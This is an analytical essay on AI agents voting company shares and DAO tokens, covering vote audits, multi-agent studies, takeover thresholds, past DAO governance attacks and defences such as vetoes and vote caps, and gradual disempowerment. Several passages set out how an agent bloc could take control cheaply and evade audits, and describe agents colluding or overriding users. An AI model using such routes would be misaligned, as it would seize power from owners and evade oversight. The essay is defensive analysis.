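An owner whose agent votes on 5,000 proposals could check 100 of the votes at random. If the agent were wrong 5% of the time, she would have a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake. But if somebody had tampered with the agent's vote on a single merger, she would have only a 2% chance of checking that vote. Owners could do better by pooling their reviews. If 10,000 of them each reviewed five votes from the same 5,000 proposals, every proposal would get about ten reviews. That should usually be enough to flag a proposal on which half the agents went wrong,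 though it would also raise a few false alarms. Auditors should also sample close and valuable votes more heavily, since a manipulator would have little reason to change the others.

Auditors can also rerun a vote after an irrelevant change, such as reversing the order of the options, translating the proposal or removing the company's name. If the vote changes, the owner's preferences can't be the reason. To do this, auditors need a record of everything the agent read and access to the same version of the model. Lee and Souther could repeat their results exactly because they ran a downloadable model on their own computers with random variation switched off. An owner who uses a supplier's online service may no longer have access to last year's model.

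Neither rerunning a vote nor reading the agent's written reasons reliably shows why it voted as it did. A model that always leans towards the board will give the same answer in every rerun. The written reasons are more text from the same model, and may omit whatever actually decided the vote. An audit could therefore establish that agents had departed from their owners' wishes on mergers, but the auditor would need evidence from the supplier to show that someone had arranged this deliberately.

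### When many agents work together

Each of these tests covers one agent at a time. In a DAO, hundreds of agents might discuss a proposal, negotiate changes and then vote. Two studies from late 2026 compare groups of agents with a single agent.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch nearly every case and keep costs low, but could not fully do both. A single agent usually put more weight on catching cases than a team of one manager and eight programmers did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the same model's team scored only 3 points lower on safety,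 so a good result on one task does not reliably predict a good result on another.

Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for another. Team members tested the finished program less often than the single agent, noticed fewer dangerous results and were less likely to fix those they noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage, but much less on the news task. Neither reviewing each other's work nor a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

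Voting agents might behave the same way, though the 59 points don't apply to them because they don't build a program together. Someone has to check that the code in a DAO proposal matches its description. If 300 agents each consider only whether their owner would like the description, all 300 could approve a proposal that empties the treasury. A DAO could reduce this risk by giving one agent or person the job of checking the code and the power to delay the vote.

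*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is closer to the case of Ana and her fellow owners, because each agent in a team served a different user. The paper compares these teams with a single coordinator serving everybody, in 77 scenarios where users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. With Claude Opus 5, teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible result on the computing budget, compared with 64% for the coordinator. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

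In group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request but often acted before reading it. Agents also overrode one another's choices in about two-thirds to three-quarters of team runs, depending on the model.

This is a weak argument for a single fund manager over a separate agent for each saver. A ballot adds up votes by a fixed rule, so Ana's agent can't delete her neighbour's vote or use up a shared budget by voting first. The coordinator in these experiments also saw every user's request and had no interests of its own, whereas a fund manager rarely knows what savers want. In the clinic, teams of Claude agents with clearer instructions beat the coordinator, and Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%.

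Anthis and colleagues simulated 5,947 negotiations between AI agents. The results apply better to bargaining before a vote, such as over a budget or the wording of a proposal, than to the vote itself. Agents got more of what they wanted if their users told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those on Mistral Large had the least. An owner whose agent is more cooperative or runs on a weaker model might therefore get less of what she wants in the negotiation, even if the agent then votes exactly as she wishes.

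### A trial that would settle it

None of these experiments compared real votes with what the share or token owners wanted. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* calls for researchers to collect shareholders' own votes on existing proposals and then run pilots with fund managers. A good trial might recruit 1,000 owners, let their agents vote for a year and ask each owner how they would have voted in a random sample of 20 of those votes. Owners would have to answer before seeing what the agent did, because people tend to accept an answer they have been shown. They would also need both sides' arguments, enough time and the option of having no opinion.

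Some owners should answer the same questions again a month later. If an owner matches her own earlier answers only 85% of the time, it would be unfair to expect her agent to match them 95% of the time. Researchers should also compare the agents with simple rules, such as following the board, following the proxy adviser ISS or always voting in favour.

Votes on which an owner disagrees with the majority matter most. An agent that matches its owner 90% of the time could be wrong on nearly all of these, like Ana's agent in the DAO of ten. If agents matched dissenting owners almost as often as those owners gave the same vote when asked again, and the agents' mistakes were not concentrated on the same proposals, that would be good evidence that they vote as the owners would. If agents did well only when the owner sided with the majority, they would be predicting the majority's vote rather than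 the owner's, and owners who disagreed would be better off abstaining.

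## How large a holding gives agents control

Agents that vote the same way form a voting bloc, even if nobody arranged it. The number of votes the bloc needs for control depends mainly on how many other holders vote. A bloc's "holding" here means all the votes its agents decide, whether they control a wallet, have authority to vote for owners like Ana, or direct a company that legally owns the shares.

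### The votes a bloc needs

Suppose a company has 1,000 votes and a bloc holds 240 of them. If the other shareholders cast 30% of the remaining 760 votes, the bloc wins even if all 228 go against it.

More generally, let *a* be the bloc's share of all votes, *t* the turnout among the other holders and *q* the fraction of those voters who side with the bloc. The votes in favour are *a* + (1 − *a*)*tq* and the votes against are (1 − *a*)*t*(1 − *q*). The first is larger than the second when

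*a*/(1 − *a*) > *t*(1 − 2*q*)

| Turnout of other holders | Bloc needs, if no other voter agrees | If 25% agree | If 40% agree | If none agree and the quorum is half of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 47.8% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 4.8% | 2.0% | 44.4% |
| 30% | 23.1% | 13.0% | 5.7% | 28.6% |
| 77% | 43.5% | 27.8% | 13.3% | 43.5% |

A bloc's holding should be called control only if the bloc can win without support from any other voter. A bloc with 13.3% at a company with 77% turnout can decide close votes, but it loses whenever the other voters clearly disagree with it. It still has a lot of influence, because it could choose proposals that nearly half the other voters already support.

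The formula also treats turnout as fixed. Many holders don't vote because they expect the same result either way, but some would if they saw a takeover coming. A bloc that relies on low turnout is therefore most likely to win if other holders don't notice it.

### Quorums and mergers

A company's quorum is usually half of all votes, and opponents who vote count towards it. With 30% turnout among other shareholders, a bloc of 25% outvotes its opponents, but only 47.5% of all votes are present. The bloc needs 28.6% to meet the quorum as well. At 77% turnout among other shareholders, the quorum makes no difference.

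This kind of quorum can give opponents a reason not to vote. If a bloc holds 30% of the votes and the usual 30% of the remaining 70% are cast against it, the bloc wins by 30 to 21, because its opponents bring turnout to 51% and so meet the quorum. If they all stayed away, there would be no quorum and the bloc could not pass anything.

Compound, a crypto lending system run by a DAO, counts only votes in favour towards a proposal's quorum, so voting against a proposal doesn't help it reach quorum. The quorum is 400,000 votes, or 4% of the 10 million COMP tokens, and a bloc with that many tokens can reach it alone.

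Mergers are different because they need a majority of all outstanding shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. A bloc without allies would need more than 50% of the shares to approve a merger, but could block one with much less. If holders of 77% of the other shares vote, all in favour, a bloc with 35.1% can stop the deal.

### Turnout at companies and in DAOs

The 23.1% threshold applies to a company owned entirely by small investors, who vote about 30% of the time. Few listed companies have only small investors. Retail investors hold roughly 30% of Goldman Sachs, according to Hunter. If they voted at the usual retail rate and the other holders voted at the institutional rate of 77%, overall turnout would be 63% and the threshold would be 38.6%. Turnout in Goldman's 2025 vote on bonuses was higher, at about 75%, which raises the threshold to near 43%.

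Standing instructions to vote with the board could change these figures considerably. If every small holder in the first Goldman example who does not now vote enrolled in such a programme, a bloc opposing the board would need 45.6%. A bloc siding with the board would need only 29.5%, even if every voter outside the programme opposed it. Agents that vote faithfully for small owners would generally make a takeover harder. If they raised turnout to 90%, a bloc that nobody else supported would need 47.4%.

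DAOs have far lower turnout. In the newest large dataset, which covers 54 DAOs, votes cast on recent proposals came to 4.3% of the token supply in the median DAO (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, *Systematizing DAO Governance*, 2026). The mean was 9.4%, because a few DAOs have much higher turnout. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) puts typical participation at about 5% of circulating tokens, and *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 6.3%.

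If other holders vote at the average turnout of 4.3%, a bloc needs only 4.1% of all tokens to outvote them. It would probably need more in an important vote, since most of the proposals in that average are routine. But the threshold has an upper limit in DAOs where holders must delegate their tokens, to themselves or to somebody else, before a vote opens. If other holders have delegated only 10% of their tokens by then, their turnout can't exceed 10%, even if the proposal alarms them. A bloc with just over 9.1% of all tokens is then certain to outvote them.

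Voting power is also very concentrated. *Fairness in Token Allocation Delegation* (Messias, 2025) repeats an earlier finding that Compound proposals needed an average of only 2.84 voters to reach half the votes. Madhwal and colleagues' data suggest that little has changed. Among the 52 DAOs with figures for individual delegates, the largest delegate had a median of 42% of the delegated votes and the ten largest had 98%. In the median DAO, two delegates together had more than half. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where the delegated votes were enough to meet the quorum, one delegate could meet it alone.

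Concentration of voting power makes the formula less reliable, because turnout may depend on whether one person votes. A bloc with 5% could win one vote easily and lose the next because a founder with 15% took part. Concentration also gives an agent a much cheaper way to gain control than buying tokens. An agent that became the largest delegate in the median DAO would cast 42% of the delegated votes without owning any tokens. Holders could revoke that authority, but they would first have to notice a problem.

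### Takeovers that needed no AI

Even a very high voting threshold gives little protection if someone can borrow the votes for a few seconds. An attacker took over Beanstalk this way in April 2022. Beanstalk's emergency proposals needed two-thirds of the voting power, so low turnout did not reduce the number of votes required. The attacker made a proposal, waited the compulsory 24 hours and then borrowed the votes with a flash loan. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) gives the attacker's share of the votes as 80%, higher than most accounts, but either figure was enough to pass the proposal. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a study of attacks on DAOs, put the attacker's profit at about $76 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) reported the theft of about $77 million in users' assets, not counting Beanstalk's own tokens.

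Compound's Proposal 289 took longer and is a better model for what agents might do. A group called the Golden Boys wanted the DAO to put 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, into an investment product they had designed. An earlier version, Proposal 279, had failed with 118,530 votes for and 578,660 against, according to Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024).

In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) traced 563,790 COMP that the attackers had moved from exchanges into 29 wallets over four months. The attackers borrowed another 118,089 COMP, and the votes that came with it, from Compound's own lending system. Members on the forum suspected that they held only about 325,000.

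Voting on Compound's Proposal 289 ended on Sunday 28 July 2024. With 34 minutes left, the proposal was losing heavily. Then 563,591 votes in favour arrived, the last of them eight minutes before the close, and it passed by 682,191 to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*. The winning side had 6.8% of all COMP. The formula gives a threshold of 6.4% for that day's turnout.

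Pahari and colleagues partly blame voter apathy and write that fewer people voted against each new version. The totals don't support this for the last two versions, since opposition rose by about 55,000 votes between them. The members' main mistake was underestimating the bloc. If the bloc had held only 325,000 votes, they would have beaten it by almost two to one.

The group never received the grant. Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* reports that the Golden Boys withdrew the proposal in a deal with the DAO, and Tally lists it as cancelled. By some estimates, the grant would have given the group's leader enough COMP to influence later votes. If the group could have voted with all the COMP in the grant, winning one close vote would have increased its votes by nearly three-quarters.

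The attack was also cheaper than earlier research would have suggested. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) calculated that reversing most past votes on four platforms would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The COMP that the attackers withdrew from exchanges was worth about $27 million at the price in late July, and they kept it. Past votes are expensive to reverse because most proposals pass by a huge margin, whereas someone who writes a new proposal only has to outvote the people who turn up to oppose it.

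Small DAOs can be even cheaper to take over. On 16 November 2023 a buyer spent ten hours collecting the tokens of Indexed Finance, a portfolio manager that had lost most of its following, and then proposed to take over its remaining assets. Members narrowly voted it down. Six days later a second buyer, with more tokens, made a similar proposal that members couldn't outvote. Their only remaining defence was an earlier proposal that would have locked the assets away for good, and the buyer settled for about $10,000.

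An AI agent with enough money could do everything these attackers did. It might be better than they were at watching many DAOs for low turnout and at spreading its purchases over hundreds of wallets. But people have already shown that the method works, so DAOs need defences against it even if agents never try it.

### From 1% to control

A bloc that starts small could also gain control by saving. Suppose agents hold 1% of all shares by value, nobody withdraws anything from their holdings, and those holdings grow by 20% a year while everyone else's grow by 5%. After *n* years, the ratio of the agents' shares to everyone else's is (1/99) × (1.20/1.05)ⁿ, so the agents hold 23.1% of all shares after about 25 years.

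| Agents' annual growth, others at 5% | Years to 9.1% | Years to 23.1% | Years to 43.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 122 | 180 | 230 |
| 10% | 49 | 73 | 93 |
| 20% | 17 | 25 | 32 |
| 40% | 8 | 12 | 15 |

In the 7% row, agents invest no better than people but spend less. If everyone earns 7% and people spend two percentage points of it, the agents need 180 years to reach 23.1%. An owner that never dies or retires increases its share, but very slowly. To gain control within a human lifetime, agents would have to earn much more than people for decades.

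That seems possible for a while, since an agent can earn money from its work as well as from investments. It gets harder as the agents' holdings grow. A trading strategy that earns 20% on $10 million often fails with $10 billion, because the trades move prices against the trader. Other investors would also copy a successful agent, or buy the same model.

The assumption of no withdrawals is weaker. An agent has to pay for computing, and the legal owner of the shares, currently always a person or an organisation, may want to spend the profits. If the owner took out half of a 20% return every year, the agents would need 73 years instead of 25. The starting point is also generous, because 1% of the US stock market is worth more than $500 billion. Agents that began with 0.01% would need 60 years at a 20% return with no withdrawals.

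The compounding example describes wealth across the whole market and doesn't apply to a single company. All of a company's ordinary shares rise and fall together, so an agent's 1% of Ford stays at 1% however well Ford does. To reach 23.1%, the agent has to buy shares from other holders with money from somewhere else.

The example may also make control look further away than it is, because agents with 1% of the market don't have to spread it evenly. If they put everything into companies that make up 2.5% of the market's value, they would own 40% of each, enough to outvote everyone else at 63% turnout. They could do this as soon as they found sellers, although their buying would push up prices and they would have to disclose it.

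### When separate agents are one bloc

Most of these calculations assume that all the agents vote alike. If 80% of a bloc's votes go one way and 20% the other, its net vote is only 60% of its holding. At 30% turnout, it would then need 33.3% of all votes for control instead of 23.1%.

Agents built on the same model can vote alike without coordinating, because they may interpret a proposal the same way or make the same mistake. Such a bloc is unreliable. It might vote together on a technical question that owners never mentioned and split over executive pay, where owners' instructions differ. But it could be very large, since millions of owners might use agents built on a popular model.

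A shared operator is more worrying, because it can change every agent's instructions at once. The agents may have voted differently for years, so an auditor couldn't tell from their voting record that one company could direct them all. The auditor would need to know who can change the instructions and whether the owners would find out about a change.

Agents could also collude with each other to manipulate a DAO's votes. Xia and colleagues describe this threat as "completely unexplored" by researchers.

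Voting records can help identify a bloc if researchers look only at contested proposals, since nearly everyone votes the same way on the easy ones. If agents with different owners agree on 95% of close votes while comparable human voters agree on 60%, something the agents share is probably deciding their votes. Researchers can't tell from the records alone whether that is the model, the operator or a private agreement. Madhwal and colleagues make the same point about people, warning that a few large delegates who could together decide a vote may never have coordinated.

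### The 5% disclosure rule

US securities law requires anyone who beneficially owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose it publicly, generally within five business days. A beneficial owner is anyone who has or shares the power to vote the shares, direct their votes or sell them, even if someone else legally owns them. The law treats those who act together in acquiring, holding or selling shares as a "group" and adds up their holdings. A group doesn't need a written agreement, but voting the same way is generally not enough by itself to form one.

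Suppose 1,000 people each own 0.01% of a company, 10% in total, and all of them use agents from a firm called VoteCo.

If VoteCo can tell the agents how to vote, it directs 10% of the votes and should have to report them. If each owner writes her own instructions and VoteCo only runs the software, it probably doesn't have to report anything. That could be true even if most owners wrote one vague sentence and the model's own leanings determined nearly every vote.

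The third possibility is that the agents agree on a common vote without telling anybody. A group has to consist of persons, and AI agents are not persons. The SEC could argue that the owners acted together through their software, just as Ana buys shares when her agent places the order. But a court seems unlikely to find that 1,000 strangers formed a group through a deal none of them knew about.

If the SEC defines when clients of the same proxy adviser become a group, as President Trump asked it to consider, the rule might also cover clients of the same AI supplier. Treating them all as a group would be too harsh. Ana would have to help file a report because strangers had bought the same software. It would be simpler to make VoteCo publish its agents' share of a company's votes whenever that share exceeded 5%, whether or not VoteCo directed the agents.

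At most companies, a 5% disclosure threshold gives early warning, since a bloc without allies needs several times as much to win. The threshold would be too high for the median DAO, where 4.1% may be enough. The disclosure rule also covers registered shares and generally doesn't apply to governance tokens. A blockchain shows how many tokens each address holds, which is more than a share register shows the public, but Compound's members still missed half of the bloc when they could see all the addresses.

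### Poison pills and dual-class shares

A company's board can adopt a poison pill, a plan that dilutes any holder whose stake reaches a set limit, often between 10% and 20%. Suppose the limit is 15% and an agent's company buys 15 of 100 shares. The other holders may then buy new shares at a steep discount. If they buy one for each share they already own, the total rises to 185 and the agent's company drops from 15% to 8.1%. Few buyers trigger the plan, because they would lose so much.

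Poison pills work well against one buyer but less well against a bloc of separate owners. The board could write the pill to cover holders who act in parallel without any agreement, such as agents that share a model. Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down such a pill at the Williams Companies, a pipeline operator, in 2021. It had a 5% ownership limit and a very broad definition of acting together, and the court thought it would deter ordinary conversations between shareholders. A pill aimed at AI agents might be more likely to survive in court if it had a higher limit and the board could point to a specific threat.

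A poison pill also doesn't stop an agent from gaining authority to vote if owners keep their shares and switch to the same agent. Nobody has bought shares, so there may be nobody to dilute.

Dual-class shares give founders or other insiders extra votes. If insiders own 10% of the shares with ten votes each, they have 52.6% of the votes, so a bloc that bought every other share couldn't outvote them. This protects the company only while people control the insiders' shares. If a founder put those shares into a company that had to follow an agent's decisions, the agent would control the business with 10% of its shares. Han and colleagues note evidence that managers with extra votes often become entrenched and may put their own interests first.

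Some DAOs instead give extra votes to holders who commit to keeping their tokens for longer. At Curve, a token exchange, members get votes by locking up their tokens, and locking a token for four years gives four times as many votes as locking it for one. This stops people from voting with tokens borrowed through flash loans. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* proposes a related defence that weights votes by how long the holder has had the tokens.

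Rules that give tokens votes in proportion to how long they are locked could help an AI bloc, though. People lock up less because they may need the money for a house or an illness. Agents with few expenses can leave their tokens locked for longer. If they held 10% of the tokens and locked them for four years, while everyone else locked theirs for one, they would have 30.8% of the votes.

### Delays and vetoes

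Delays would have helped more at Compound. Pahari and colleagues examined 48 DAOs and found that only four had protection against a last-minute surge of votes. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day of voting. Under either rule, Proposal 289 would probably have failed, since its opponents needed fewer than 50,000 more votes and would have had time to find them.

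A delay after the vote gives members time to sell their tokens or withdraw their money, but it can stop the proposal only if somebody has the power to cancel it. Nine of the DAOs that vote on the blockchain had no such delay, and the rest waited between one and three days.

The most effective defence so far has been a person or committee with a veto. Pahari and colleagues counted ten attacks by people who had acquired tokens. Five failed, which they credit to a trusted party that could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. The attack on Yuan Finance succeeded when the vetoer did nothing. Compound appointed a vetoer after Proposal 289. Fifteen of the 48 DAOs had no such check, and seven, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, had all three of Compound's weaknesses.

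A veto takes the final say away from token holders. At Venus, another lending system, the vetoer cancelled a proposal to take over the treasury although a majority of the votes cast supported it. That was surely right, but the same power could stop a proposal to replace the vetoer. A DAO could reduce this danger by letting the vetoer delay a proposal for a month instead of cancelling it, and by holding a second vote with a higher quorum.

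### Identity checks and a cap on agents' votes

Splitting tokens between wallets makes no difference under token-weighted voting, because 10,000 tokens carry 10,000 votes either way. It matters a lot under rules designed to restrain large holders, such as quadratic voting, where an address's votes are the square root of its tokens. Under that rule, 10,000 tokens carry 100 votes in one wallet, 1,000 votes when spread evenly over 100 wallets, and the full 10,000 votes when spread over 10,000 wallets. The title of *Concave is the New Linear* refers to this return to one vote per token. An agent can create wallets almost for free, so a DAO with such a rule has to check that each voter is a different person.

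An identity check can limit each person to one account, but it can't establish who decides how the account votes. A bloc could pay people to pass the check and hand over their keys. The check would make a takeover slower and more expensive, which may be enough protection for a small DAO. It would also exclude members who joined because they wanted to stay anonymous.

In a May 2026 survey, Xia and colleagues define a direct limit that caps AI agents' combined voting power at a set fraction of the total. They report that no DAO currently enforces such a limit and that a DAO's smart contracts couldn't enforce one alone. A smart contract can't distinguish an agent's wallet from a person's, so agents would have to disclose that they are agents, and those planning a takeover would be the least likely to do so.

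The effect of a cap also depends on whether it applies to all tokens or only to the votes cast. Agents capped at 10% of all tokens could still outvote everyone else in a DAO with 4.3% turnout. Capping their share of the votes cast would be much safer. With at most 10% of those votes, agents could win only if more than 44.4% of the other votes went the same way.

Any cap also has to distinguish between agents that vote on their own behalf and agents that vote on behalf of people. If Ana's agent follows her instructions, counting its vote towards the cap could block her vote because too many other owners also used software. A fairer rule would exempt agents that follow an owner's specific instructions and cap the votes that any one operator can direct. Companies could apply this rule more easily than DAOs, because brokers already know their customers and could ask which service fills in their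 voting forms.

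## Does human ownership keep humans in control

People could own every share in a company and still have little influence over it. The thresholds for control are based on the votes that agents decide, but AI systems can also gain influence through advice and reports, and nobody measures that influence.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in one role after another, even if no AI system tries to take power.

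### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution "aligned" if it broadly gives people what they want. People keep institutions aligned partly by deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. Institutions also need people as workers, customers, soldiers and officials, so they have a reason to look after people even when nobody is protesting. Kulveit and colleagues consider this need the more important influence, and easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

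Companies need people as workers and customers. In the US, pay for work makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did the work, wages would shrink and households would have less to spend. Companies would sell relatively more goods to each other, such as chips and electricity for data centres. They would also let AI choose suppliers, staff and investments. Each manager could have a sensible reason to delegate, because a firm that insisted on human approval for each decision would be slower than its rivals.

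The weakest step in the thesis is from lost wages to lost influence. People who own enough shares could spend dividends instead of wages and so keep influencing what companies make. The thesis therefore depends heavily on whether ownership gives people real control.

The economic change would affect culture, because companies would pay for AI-written news, entertainment and advice that would help shape people's opinions about AI. It would also affect the state, because a government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has much less need for healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens.

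*Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing tokens (here, the units of text that AI models process) before governments lose interest in doing so. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for the last two. Saudi Arabia is better evidence that a state can make its citizens fairly comfortable while giving them little say. Norway also has plenty of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any, so the order probably matters.

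Taxing AI companies and distributing the money would replace lost wages, but people would then depend on the state for their income while the state depended less on them. Arbel and colleagues face a similar problem in defending their A-corps, companies that AI systems would run for human owners. They answer that the gains from automation will go to someone in any case, and that other kinds of disempowerment have political remedies. Their answer is reasonable as long as voters can still get those remedies passed.

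*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This objection has some force against predictions about the whole labour market, but less against predictions about company votes, because today's models can already read a ballot and recommend how to vote.

### One company in five steps

Suppose Norwell is a listed company that makes pumps. Fund managers hold most of its shares on behalf of savers, and small investors hold the rest, including Ana, who has 1,000. No AI system owns anything in this example.

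At first, an AI system only gives advice. It reads the ten items on Norwell's ballot and recommends a vote on each, much as Proxy IQ does for JPMorgan's portfolio managers. The owners and managers keep all their authority to vote. Ana could ignore the advice and read the proposals herself in 100 minutes. For a fund manager with 3,000 such meetings, the reading would take 5,000 hours and cost $500,000 at $100 an hour. That is one cent for every $90,000 at a firm that manages $4.5 trillion, but 0.05% of assets at a firm with $1 billion in the same companies, which is about the total fee of a cheap index fund.

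Next, the advice becomes the default, and software submits the recommended vote unless somebody objects. Objecting takes one click, but working out when to object takes effort, and a fund manager earns little by doing it. If a better vote would make Norwell worth $10 million more and a fund holds 1% of it, the fund's savers gain $100,000, and a manager who charges 0.05% earns an extra $50 a year. Ana can still override the default for her own 1,000 shares. For the shares in her fund, she can only complain or move her money, unless the fund passes its votes on to her.

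Norwell's directors then come to rely on AI reports about sales, safety and candidates for chief executive, though they still have the legal power to decide. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, so following the reports is usually safe for them. They could commission a second opinion, but people would take weeks to write it, and another AI system might repeat the same mistakes.

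Ana could try to replace the directors. Under SEC rules, she would have to ask the holders of at least 67% of the votes to support her candidates. The investment firm Trian expected to spend about $25 million on its unsuccessful campaign for seats on Disney's board in 2024. A campaign at Norwell would cost less, but still far more than Ana's 1,000 shares are worth.

In the fourth step, Norwell and four other companies that rely on agents in the same way buy 10% stakes in one another. The other four now own 40% of Norwell between them, and their boards have authorised agents to vote those shares. The agents support the existing directors at all five companies, perhaps only because stable boards make the agents' forecasts more accurate.

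Human investors still own the whole group, but they can vote only the 60% of Norwell that they hold directly. They hold another 24% through one other company, 9.6% through two, and so on, which adds up to 100%.

| Votes held within the group | Share of outside votes needed to defeat it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 25.0% |
| 30% | 42.9% |
| 40% | 66.7% |
| 45% | 81.8% |

If the group held 40% of the votes, two-thirds of all outside votes would have to go against it just to tie, so a 63% turnout would not be enough. Ana could sell her shares, which would protect her money but leave the boards in place. To replace them, she would have to help organise a campaign with a higher turnout than most companies ever get.

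Existing law would slow this down but not clearly stop it. Each company would have to disclose its 10% stakes, and US law generally treats a company as an investment fund once such holdings exceed 40% of its assets. Delaware bars a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, but only if the parent controls a majority of the subsidiary's votes. Japan's similar rule applies from a quarter of the votes, so it would not cover 10% stakes either. Japanese companies used cross-holdings for decades to protect their managers from takeovers. They have sold many of these shares since the 1990s, partly under pressure from regulators and foreign investors, so people can undo such an arrangement, but it may take a generation.

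Finally, a legislator proposes to remove the votes from cross-held shares. Norwell's agents forecast that this would make a takeover more likely, and its human directors approve a budget to lobby against the bill. Ana has one vote in the next election, the same as any director, and the group's 40% of Norwell's shares gives it no votes there. Her main difficulty is finding enough other people who care about cross-holdings.

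In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, proposes a rule that would help her. Companies could spend on politics only under a plan that a supermajority of shareholders had approved. If that meant two-thirds of the votes cast, then at 63% turnout the group would need the support of about 31% of Norwell's outside voters. A simple-majority rule would not have protected those voters, since the group could have approved the plan alone.

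Ana has lost a lot of influence by this point, but the loss isn't permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human influence at a given moment from 0 to 1, and calls a loss permanent only if people have no realistic means of reversing it. Norwell's outside owners would score low on board elections, but a statute could restore their influence if voters could still get one passed.

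### Landowners and industrialists

Norwell's owners lost control while keeping all their shares. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher cited by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that such owners could also lose their share of the economy. His example is English landowners, who owned most of the country's capital and dominated Parliament before the Industrial Revolution. Over the next century or two, they lost their lead to people who built factories, canals and railways.

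Millidge gives several reasons why owning the old capital did not secure ownership of the new. The most profitable kinds of assets had hardly existed before, and many factory owners started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting, so landowners often had no chance to buy in. Landlords also couldn't tell how much a site was worth to a mill builder, so they charged too little rent. Investors in a fast-growing AI economy could have the same trouble, because index funds hold companies that are already listed and much of the growth may happen elsewhere.

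Even if new owners capture only a small part of growth, this matters if growth is fast enough. Suppose total wealth grows by 3% a year and new owners capture a tenth of the growth that would otherwise go to existing owners. The existing owners' wealth then grows by 2.7% a year, and their share of the total slowly falls.

| Growth in total wealth | Years to halve their share if new owners capture 10% | If new owners capture 50% |
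|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 238 | 47 |
| 30% a year | 30 | 6 |

The existing owners get richer in every case. At 30% growth with a 10% leak, their wealth is more than a thousand times larger by the time their share has halved. This is a very good outcome for owners who mainly want a comfortable life.

The comparison has a serious gap, though, because the industrialists were people who could own what they built. AI agents can't do so unless legislators adopt something like the property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. Until then, the wealth that today's shareholders lose goes to other people, such as the founders of AI companies, or to legal wrappers with a person or organisation somewhere behind them. The landowners also had no industrialists working faithfully for them, whereas an investor with a capable and faithful agent would be much better placed to find the new assets. But Ana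 would first have to know that her agent was faithful.

### Three replies

The simplest reply is that owners would notice and replace their agents. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique of the paper, points out that a slow loss of influence gives people time to understand what is happening, and that AI could help them respond. If things got really bad, nearly everyone would want to fix them.

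How well this works depends on who the owner is. If one person owned all of Norwell, she could dismiss its agents immediately and accept lower profits. Thousands of scattered owners would have to agree first. And if replacing the agents cut profits by 5%, a fund manager might prefer to sell shares in Norwell and buy shares in a competitor that had kept its agents. A law that applied to all the competitors would remove that problem, but foreign companies might still have an advantage.

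Another reply is that people could live on their assets, as retired people do. *Prefer Law to Values*, an older blog post, compares preparing for an age of highly capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. You would have few skills to offer, so you'd mostly want the inhabitants to be law-abiding enough to respect your property. *Dos Capital* questions the assumption that people would keep that property over time. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* adds, in the discussion below the critique, that a pensioner who loses their pension might starve, unlike someone who loses their savings but can still work.

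The retirement argument is about income, so it could be right even if people lost control. Retired shareholders don't usually run the companies that pay their dividends. Kulveit and colleagues call a similar outcome "relative disempowerment", in which people stay prosperous but have less and less say in what the economy produces.

The strongest reply is that power would go to a few people instead of to AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions how an AI system that does what its owner wants could take control away from that owner. If AI earns no wages and owns no capital, all income goes to people, though only to a few. The critique's guess is that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly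 expects AI that replaces labour to entrench those who are already powerful.

One of the paper's co-authors replied that AI systems in a large organisation will serve the organisation, not necessarily the person nominally in charge. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the name of His Majesty, who has almost no say in how it is spent. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their powers quietly, since Charles I was executed first. The history does seem closer to a series of takeovers than to a slow drift, but the monarchy still kept its formal authority for centuries after losing the power behind it.

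I think the reply is right about the near future. Norwell's agents run on somebody's model, and whoever can change their instructions has more power over the company than its shareholders do. That person might be a supplier's chief executive or a founder with ten votes per share. Humans would then control Norwell, but that wouldn't reassure Ana much.

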